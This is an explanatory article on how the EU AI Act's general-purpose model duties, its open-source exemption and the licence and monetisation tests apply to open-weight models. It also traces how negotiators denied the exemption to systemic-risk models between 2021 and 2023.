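# How the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations apply to open-weight general-purpose models

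## What does the AI Act require of general-purpose AI models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the *models* underneath those products, but only general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. For example, a company can build a customer-service bot, a coding assistant and a translation tool on the same language model.

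The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition has no measurable threshold, so the European Commission has added a rule of thumb. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. The test is only indicative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech competently.

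The duties fall on the model's provider, the person or body that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free. The provider can be based anywhere. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, through an online interface or inside a product. An exception covers models that a provider uses only in inessential internal processes, with no effect on anyone's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not apply to systemic-risk models, the most capable class.

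### What publishing the weights means

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program that runs the finished model is short and often public. Most of the money spent on developing a model goes into producing the weights, but they can be stored in ordinary files. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

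A developer that keeps its model's weights closed runs the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can filter and log those requests, block accounts, replace the model with a corrected version or shut it down. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, whatever the licence permits. Anyone can then download the files from a public repository such as Hugging Face and run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see their requests. Users can also train the model further to change how it behaves, including what it refuses to do.

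In practice nobody can reverse this. The developer can delete its own upload, which stops new downloads from that page, but it cannot delete other people's copies, and anyone who holds a copy can upload it again elsewhere. If the developer releases a corrected version, users of the old one can ignore it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it only restrains people who respect it or whom the developer can find and sue. A quick withdrawal might still help, for example within hours or when the model is so large that few people can run it, but no developer can count on that.

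Rules that require work before release are therefore more effective for open-weight models than for closed ones, while rules that let providers fix problems after release are less effective.

### The two tiers of duties

Chapter V imposes basic duties on providers of all general-purpose models and additional duties on providers of systemic-risk models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the basic duties if it meets certain conditions and the model is not classified as systemic-risk.

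| Provision | What the provider must do | Closed model below the line | Open-source model below the line | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation ready for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Inform firms that build the model into their own systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
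| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 54 | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
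| Article 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The provider must document the model separately for the authorities and for downstream firms. The file for the authorities covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep this file current and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can also request it on behalf of a national authority. The file for downstream firms covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for building the model into a product, and the training data. The provider must supply this file without being asked, because those firms need it to meet their own obligations under the Act.

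The copyright duty refers to a 2019 directive that lets rights holders opt their works out of automated text and data mining. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, providers must identify and comply with these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The public summary of training content must follow a template from the AI Office. Open-source providers have both duties, which makes sense because nobody can tell from a model's weights which books it was trained on.

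Article 55 then adds its four duties on top of these, and the provider must also notify the Commission that it has, or will have, such a model. The European Commission describes the four as follows:

- **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document the results.
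- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider looks for systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, and for their sources in the model's development, its release or its use, and reduces them.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider reports serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider protects both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with theft among the dangers in view.

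These duties apply throughout the model's life. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, that life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that gives a model its general abilities, and includes whatever the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The provider must assess risk throughout, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. For an open-weight model, publication is presumably the most important of these decisions. After publication, the model runs largely on other people's machines, but the provider's duties continue. The wording of the four duties is the same however a provider releases its model.

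### What counts as a systemic risk

Everything in the second tier depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that firms build on it and the people who use them.

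High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve and risks evolve.

The words "specific to" greatly limit which risks count. A model that can write passable spam in bulk may cause real trouble, but so can hundreds of weaker models, so the risk is hardly specific to the most capable ones. Expert-level help with cyberattacks would be a much clearer case if only the best few models could provide it.

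Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to this restriction. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one part, and scholars study how failures spread between institutions. The AI Act instead locates the risk in the capabilities of individual models. Hacker and colleagues see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. One of their categories of systemic risk is a single model that underlies hundreds of applications, so that one flaw affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once. A popular open-weight model of modest size could fit that description well. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, but Hacker and colleagues argue that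 the criteria for doing so are also tied to the most advanced models.

This criticism seems right about the word "systemic", but it is weaker against Article 55 itself. Adversarial testing and protection against theft suit dangers that a provider can find by examining its own model, and no single provider could do much about many firms' models failing together. Because the definition is narrow, harm from the wide use of an unremarkable open-weight model, however serious, mostly falls under other parts of the law.

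### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Discussions of these duties tend to cite three texts together, but the texts have very different legal force. The Act is binding law, directly applicable in every member state.

The Guidelines of 18 July 2025 explain how the Commission interprets which duties apply to whom. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has said it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a provider that prefers another interpretation should expect to defend it in court. Several points that matter for open-weight developers, including the 10^23 figure, come from the Guidelines rather than the text of the Act.

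The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is a voluntary set of concrete measures, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses this benefit for that subject only. A provider that does not sign has the same duties but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, expects this to be more work. Its *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says that non-signatories have to supply detailed explanations or gap analyses and should prepare for closer scrutiny.

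Signing the Code does not settle whether a provider complies either. The Act grants a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming a provider complies, only to providers that meet a European harmonised standard. These are technical standards from the official standards bodies, and the Code is not one of them.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and have applied immediately to providers of any general-purpose model placed on the EU market since then, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It used that year to encourage providers to sign the Code. The AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines, began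 to apply, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of an open-weight model published in 2024 can still document and evaluate it, but cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Guidelines offer some relief by not requiring providers to retrain old models, or make them "unlearn" data, where this is technically or economically infeasible and the provider justifies this in its documentation.

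The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act for the first time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It postponed nothing for general-purpose models, and it left Articles 51 to 55, the provisions on fines for model providers and the three dates above unchanged.

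The Omnibus changed one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6). Previously, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, a formal legal instrument, and so give it general validity across the Union. Now it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the recital (the explanatory preamble), formal approval is unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and confer no presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, but the same recital makes it fairly clear that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

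The Omnibus also addresses open release in connection with a new ban. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it expects providers to correct misuse that comes to light. Its recitals distinguish providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, who could monitor for misuse, from other providers. The corrective steps a provider must take depend on what is reasonable given its release strategy, and the recitals give open-source releases as an example. The ban applies to AI systems and does not change the duties in Chapter V. Article 55 has no comparable wording about how a provider releases its model.

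## What does the open-source exemption cover, and which licences qualify?

Two provisions of the AI Act contain the exemption. Article 53(2) frees providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information about the model to firms that build it into their own products. Article 54(6) frees those based outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. Both apply only if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, including the weights, together with information on its architecture and usage. Neither provision covers providers of systemic-risk models, a limit that negotiators agreed on only late in the bargaining over the Act.

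The representative must check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. Without the exemption, a university spin-off in Seoul would have to find, and presumably pay, somebody in Europe to do this. Not needing a representative may well be the most valuable part of the exemption for small developers abroad.

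Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the content used for training, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities when those authorities use their powers.

| Model | Documentation, downstream information, EU representative | Copyright policy, training summary | Article 55 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the systemic-risk line, free and open-source licence | No | Yes | No |
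| Below the line, published weights but a more restrictive licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Below the line, closed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above the line, open or closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example for each of the first two rows. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, qualifies for the exemption, while Meta's Llama 3-8B doesn't, even though anyone can download its weights.

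Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from Article 55, but crossing the systemic-risk threshold adds more duties for an open-source provider than for a closed one. Suppose two companies outside the EU each train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then a successor with 2 × 10^25. The closed company already has its documentation and its representative, so it adds only the Article 55 duties. The open-source company had only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, so it must add the Article 55 duties and the three duties it was previously exempt from.

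The choice of licence therefore affects a provider's obligations only for models trained with roughly 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Above that range, a provider that uses even the most permissive licence has the same obligations as the provider of a closed model.

### Why the exemption stops at risk

Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and growth, and that publishing the weights with information on architecture and usage ensures "high levels of transparency and openness". The three duties the exemption lifts all concern transparency. On this reasoning, a provider that has already published its model and this information doesn't need to describe the model again for a regulator.

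This works fairly well for downstream firms. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the published usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. It should also include the instructions and tools a firm needs to build the model into a product. That is most of what the provider would otherwise have had to give the firm. The authorities lose more information, because nobody can work out the training process or the energy consumption from the weights.

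The same reasoning explains why providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Recital 104 notes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or the provider's compliance with copyright law.

Transparency is a weak reason to exempt open models from the Article 55 duties. Published weights don't show whether the provider has tested the model for risks such as its usefulness in cyberattacks, and publishing them doesn't make the model less useful for such attacks. Recital 104 says only that, for models with systemic risk, openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a provider. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, reads this to mean that open-source status does not sufficiently reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

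Publishing a model can reduce risk somewhat, because independent researchers can examine it and find flaws that the provider missed. But they start after publication, when the provider can no longer recall the copies, so their work can't replace an evaluation before release.

It is less obvious why open models with systemic risk lose the exemption from the documentation duties, since they are just as transparent as other open models. The recital gives no separate reason. The AI Office probably could not judge a provider's risk assessment without knowing how the provider had trained and tested the model.

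### The licence test

The European Commission accepts a licence only if it gives everyone four specific rights. The Act does not list approved licences.

Access means anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for security reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. Use means the provider will not charge for use of the model or restrict it through intellectual property rights. Modification means anyone may alter the model freely. Distribution means people may pass on the original or their altered version, and may put the altered version under a closed commercial licence.

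The provider can attach two conditions that are compatible with these rights. It can require credit, and it can require anyone who distributes the model or its derivatives to do so under the same or comparable terms. The Commission accepts this second condition, known as "copyleft", even though it limits the freedom to release an altered version under closed terms.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

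- The licence allows only non-commercial or research use.
- It forbids people to distribute the model or its components.
- It requires an additional licence from companies with more than a certain number of users.
- It requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

A research-only licence does not by itself qualify a model for the Act's separate research exception, which depends on the developer's purpose. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that puts an ordinary commercial model on the market and allows only researchers to download it for free gets neither this exception nor the open-source exemption.

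The test is least clear about safety clauses. In one paragraph of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that a licence should allow use without any restrictions except credit and copyleft requirements. A few paragraphs later, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Hugging Face guide takes the second passage to qualify the first, which seems the only way to reconcile them.

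A licence that bans using the model to build a competing model would not qualify, whatever safety reason the provider offered, but one that bans using it to build biological weapons presumably would. Many developers attach long acceptable-use policies that ban terrorism alongside giving unlicensed legal or medical advice. It is unclear whether a provider would lose the exemption over one disproportionate item in such a list. A cautious provider can avoid the question by using a standard licence.

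### Making money from an open model

A provider that charges for its model can lose the exemption even if the licence qualifies. This condition comes from Recital 103, under which components that a provider sells or otherwise monetises should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. It does not appear in Article 53(2) or 54(6). Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

Recital 103 counts technical support and related services as monetisation. Taken literally, this would deny the exemption to any company that gives its model away and sells support for it, which is a common way to make money from open-source software. Under the European Commission's more lenient reading, paid support counts as monetisation only if users have to buy it, or if the model would not work or be accessible without it. A provider may sell optional support, extensions and a premium version with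 advanced features, as long as the open model remains free to use.

The Commission does count several less direct arrangements as monetisation:

- **Dual licensing.** Academics use the model for free, but companies, or users above a certain scale, pay.
- **Exclusive hosting.** People can only reach the model on the provider's own platform, which charges them or shows them paid advertisements.
- **Personal data.** People must hand over personal data to get the model, unless the provider processes the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

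Under the rule on personal data, a download form that asks for a name and an email address needs a genuine security purpose. A provider that adds those addresses to its marketing list has, on this reading, monetised the model. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access through its own servers seems safe, because the Commission objects to hosting only where it is exclusive. Uploading a model to an open repository does not alone count as monetisation. The no-monetisation condition also does not apply to transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

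### Apache, MIT and Llama

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that many developers also use for models. Both let anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. According to the Hugging Face guide, both should qualify, as should OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. A provider that uses one of these licences must still publish the information on architecture and usage, so uploading only the weights under the MIT licence is not enough.

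Meta's Llama licences fail the test. Most companies can use the models commercially without paying. But under the Llama 3 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. This one affects only a few of the largest technology companies, but the Commission made no exception for high thresholds. The Llama 4 terms are even more restrictive because they also withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU.

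Failing the test means that Meta has to write two sets of documentation for a small Llama model and have a representative in the EU, which is hardly a burden for a company of its size. It would be a much greater burden for a start-up that copied Llama's terms for its own model without noticing the effect of the user threshold.

### Objections to the test

In April 2025, three months before the Guidelines came out, a cross-party group of about 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to make clear that licences like Llama's are not open source. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), is on the website of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The members wrote that Meta forbids using Llama to train other AI systems and requires anyone who builds a very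 successful product on it to negotiate a special licence.

Both complaints were somewhat overstated. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began letting people train other models on Llama's output if the names of the models they distribute start with "Llama". The user threshold is based on a company's users when the model is released, so a start-up that grows past 700 million later can keep using that version. Still, the letter was right that these are not open-source terms, and the Commission agreed about user thresholds.

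The parliamentarians also objected that companies withhold code and information about their training data, which makes it hard for smaller firms to check a model for bias or for copyright and data protection problems. The Commission did not accept this complaint. In *Open source and AI*, the consultancy inno3 similarly calls the Act's definition minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. OSI's definition of open-source AI is stricter than the Act's, requiring the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

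The Act does not rely on the weights to reveal the training data, since open-source providers must still publish a summary of it. A summary isn't enough to rebuild the model, so inno3's point about reproduction stands. But the exemption saves a provider only some paperwork and the need to appoint a representative, and few companies would publish their training data in return for that. The Act also gives no further reward to developers who release more. The Allen Institute publishes the data and code for OLMo 2 and gets the same exemption as a company that publishes only the weights and an adequate description.

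inno3 also warns that the definition invites "open washing", in which companies advertise models as open while restricting their use. Its examples are LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct. The Guidelines largely deal with this worry, at least for the exemption, because a licence like Llama's doesn't qualify. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example anyway, since Mistral released it under Apache 2.0.

Open-source advocates dislike usage restrictions even when the motive is safety. In an *OSI town hall presentation*, OSI policy analyst Jordan Maris lists arguments made by companies that OSI accuses of open washing, including that AI is more dangerous than ordinary software, which justifies restricting its use. The same dispute arose when the third draft of the Code of Practice made acceptable-use policies optional for all general-purpose models. In a forum discussion of OSI's work on the Code, *Ensuring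 Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, one participant worried that this would delight large companies with closed models. OSI's side replied that it makes no sense to write existing legal restrictions into everyone's licences, and that acceptable-use policies suit AI that a company offers as a service.

OSI's argument seems stronger. A company can enforce a usage policy on a service it runs, but hardly on weights it has published, and a licence term is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a crime. A safety clause might occasionally give the provider grounds to sue over a harmful but legal use, but it doesn't replace the work that Article 55 requires. The Commission's compromise, which allows such clauses without requiring them, at least does little harm.

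*Europe and Open Source AI*, a policy report published in August 2026, describes the definition of open-source AI as unsettled and recommends that the EU adopt OSI's version as a minimum condition for public funding. If the EU did so, a model could qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption but not for a grant.

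## How did negotiators come to deny the exemption to the most capable models?

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each adopt their own version, and the three institutions settle their differences in closed talks called trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council agreed on its terms in December 2023. Between those dates, the drafts went from imposing no duties on providers of open general-purpose models to imposing nearly all of them. Negotiators worked out the exemption for open models, and the exception for the most capable ones, only in the last weeks before that agreement.

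### From no rules for models to rules for all of them

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended use and attached most duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment. Someone who published a model online would have had no duties unless the model became part of a high-risk system.

Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the one holding this presidency drafts the compromise texts. In late 2021, Slovenia held the presidency and added an article under which releasing a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any duties, "irrespective of whether it is licensed as open source software or otherwise". *AI Act and Open Source*, a chronicle of the negotiations by Open Future, a group that campaigns for open licensing, quotes the wording.

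France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and deleted Slovenia's article. Its draft imposed some of the high-risk requirements on any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose. The new definition covered systems released as open-source software, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported when governments discussed the draft on 17 May. Czechia, which held the presidency next, kept these systems in the law but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply to them. The Council unanimously adopted this version on 6 December 2022, with a definition of general-purpose AI that still contained the words "including as open source software".

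Paul Keller wrote in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) that neither the Commission's text nor the Council's had any provisions on open source. Neither text exempted open source, but the Council's did mention it, in order to include it.

The French draft started the public argument about open models. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in 2022 that regulating them would endanger volunteer contributors and probably not make their use safer. He wanted the law to apply only once somebody used an open model for a high-risk purpose. The Future of Life Institute and nine other civil society groups argued for duties on the original developers, because a flaw in one model can reappear in several hundred products built on it. That argument applies equally to open models. Engler's argument depends on the firm using the model being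 able to find and fix the flaw, which is easier when it has the weights but still hard for a small company.

Parliament's legal affairs committee sided with Engler in 2022. Its opinion would have kept open-source AI out of the law until someone charged for supplying it, including through paid technical support. Recital 103 of the final Act has a similar rule about support. The committee did not distinguish between ordinary and highly capable models, and its opinion did not bind the rest of Parliament.

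OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. By the time Parliament settled its own, most of the attention had moved to the models behind such products. Parliament called them "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023).

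Parliament's text did contain an exemption for AI components under free and open-source licences. But its last sentence excluded foundation models, and a new Article 28b imposed duties on their providers whether they sold access to a model or published it under an open licence. Among other things, the provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts,
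- measure and log the energy that training consumed,
- set up a quality management system, and
- keep the technical documentation for ten years.

Providers would have had to comply before making a model available. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, providers would probably have had to withdraw models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 from the market immediately if the text had been in force.

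Article 28b of Parliament's text expressly covered open-source models, but Recital 12b could be read to exempt them. Under that recital, making open-source components available on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. If a model was a component, its developer could upload it without taking on Article 28b's obligations. Keller asked for the trilogue to resolve this. The final Act does so against the developers, since Recital 103 provides only that uploading to a repository is not in itself monetisation.

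### What the open-source organisations asked for

While Parliament's committees were still working on their report, eight organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Wikimedia, asked its lead negotiators to delete the sentence that excluded general-purpose models from the exemption. The organisations accepted that open systems in commercial or high-risk use should follow the rules, but Parliament kept the exclusion.

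Six of the eight tried a different request on 26 July 2023, after the trilogue had begun. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is a joint paper by EleutherAI (a research group that trains and publishes language models), Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION (a German non-profit known for its training datasets) and Open Future. They made five recommendations:

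1. Define "AI component", a term Parliament had used without saying what it covered.
2. Make clear that developing open components together and publishing them in repositories creates no duties.
3. Set up the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the research exception, so that researchers can offer public demonstrations.
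5. Set duties for foundation models in proportion to their use and scale.

The second recommendation would have settled the repository question in favour of open developers, but the fifth mattered most for the eventual deal. In it, the six organisations proposed a baseline for all foundation models, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold, which the AI Office would set and periodically review. The organisations did not ask to exempt open models above the threshold from these duties, or those below it from the baseline. They thought any successful open-source project needed good documentation anyway.

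Their objections to Article 28b were practical. They counted several hundred open models that met Parliament's definition, many from groups with no legal department. EleutherAI itself had been a volunteer group without legal personality for nearly three years, and it is unclear who in such a group would keep files for a decade. Groups that train on borrowed machines can't measure their electricity use, because only the computing cluster's owner can. A quality management system needs dedicated staff and usually a specific product.

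These are good reasons to exempt a small research project, but they barely apply to a company that can afford one of the world's largest training runs. The paper's own arguments therefore better support a threshold than a blanket exemption for open source.

### Two tiers or a code of conduct

The Commission raised a similar idea during the trilogue meeting of 2 and 3 October 2023. Open Future, relying on the French news service Contexte and its unnamed Commission sources, reported that officials proposed orally that all foundation models should follow basic practices such as documentation and testing. Models with significant impact would face further duties, perhaps including outside audits. The threshold was still unclear, though one source mentioned size as a possible criterion. Open Future noted the proposal's resemblance to the July paper but did not show that the Commission took the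 idea from that paper.

Negotiators discussed the models again on 24 October. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November, the Spanish presidency told the other governments that the meeting had explored possible compromises on foundation models but reached no agreement. This contradicts ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, which later described the tiered approach as "previously agreed" in a trilogue.

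By then France, Germany and Italy had come out against the tiers. Their two-page "non-paper" (an informal statement of governments' positions), *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), has the date 18 November in its file name. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate AI systems. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they called untested norms.

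The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and its limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check whether developers applied the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting this, the EU could create a system of sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

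The paper does not mention open source. Under its proposal, open and closed developers alike would have had to write model cards, with no further duties for more capable models. An exemption would have been almost pointless, since an open developer that publishes a decent description of its model has already done most of what a model card requires.

Many people at the time attributed the paper to lobbying by two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, then the best-known European developers of large language models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that November that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Mistral also had good access to the French government through Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Germany.

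The companies wanted what the three governments proposed, but it is harder to establish how much they influenced those governments. The paper names neither company. It mentions the hope that "European players can emerge", but a government might hold that hope without prompting. Support for the position also extended beyond start-ups. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies, led 15 industry associations in asking negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of these models. Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably gave the French and German governments a national reason to support a position that much of the industry already held.

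Parliament rejected the paper, and its negotiators cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported the next day that the Council was not expected to have a majority for statutory rules on foundation models. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries had about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more government.

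On 28 November a group of AI researchers and other experts warned the German government that people would regard an AI Act without rules for foundation models as a "historic failure". Critics also objected that a code without outside checks or penalties would be little more than a statement of good intentions. That criticism was fair for the first phase, although the paper left room for checks and later sanctions. The paper's more serious weakness was that sanctions would follow only repeated breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model and still comply in full if it described the model accurately.

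According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code if the Act also contained basic obligations, such as giving technical information to the firms that build on a model.

### The exemption and its limit appear together

The Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent the governments another note, dated 28 November, that combined binding duties with codes of practice. The presidency asked them whether they could accept an exemption for "open source AI models which do not pose a systemic risk". The note seems to be the first published negotiating document to set out both the exemption for open models and its limit. The presidency was still only asking about the exemption, and the draft articles attached to the note had no open-source clause.

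Those articles were rather different from the final Act. A model would have counted as systemic-risk if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Providers of *all* general-purpose models would have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Providers of systemic-risk models would also have had to mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The definition of a general-purpose model applied "regardless of the way the model is released on the market". The final Act keeps this clause but replaces "released" with "placed".

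Within about a week the Commission had drafted the exemption. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name dates it to 6 December, the day the final session began, contains two competing versions of it:

- **An exclusion from the whole Regulation.** The Act would not apply to models under a free and open-source licence if the provider published the weights and information on architecture and usage. A short list of duties would still apply, including everything in Article D, the future Article 55.
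- **An exemption from one article.** The basic duties would not apply to models under a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". A separate paragraph withheld this exemption from systemic-risk models.

Both versions leave a provider of an open systemic-risk model with the Article D duties. The second also restores the basic documentation duties. The final Act follows the second version on this point, which is why providers of these models have the full set of duties.

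The draft also contains signs of a dispute about copyright. In the first version, the duty to have a copyright policy is in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. The second version keeps only the duty in "paragraph 1(e)", but the redrafted article has no point (e). In the November draft, point (e) was the summary of training content, so the drafters had presumably written the clause for the older numbering and not updated it. If so, an open-source provider would at one stage have had to publish the summary but would not have needed a copyright policy.

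| Date | Text | Open-source general-purpose AI | Special rule for the most capable open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No duties unless part of a high-risk system | No |
| Late 2021 | Slovenian draft | No duties from release itself, whatever the licence | No |
| May 2022 | French draft | Covered if high-risk use is possible | No |
| December 2022 | Council position | Covered, with details left to the Commission | No |
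| June 2023 | Parliament position | Components exempt, foundation models covered | No |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish presidency's note | Exemption floated as a question | Yes, no exemption |
| 6 December 2023 | Commission compromise | Exemption drafted in two versions | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP or if designated |
| 2024 | Final Act | Exempt from documentation and representative duties | Yes, no exemption |

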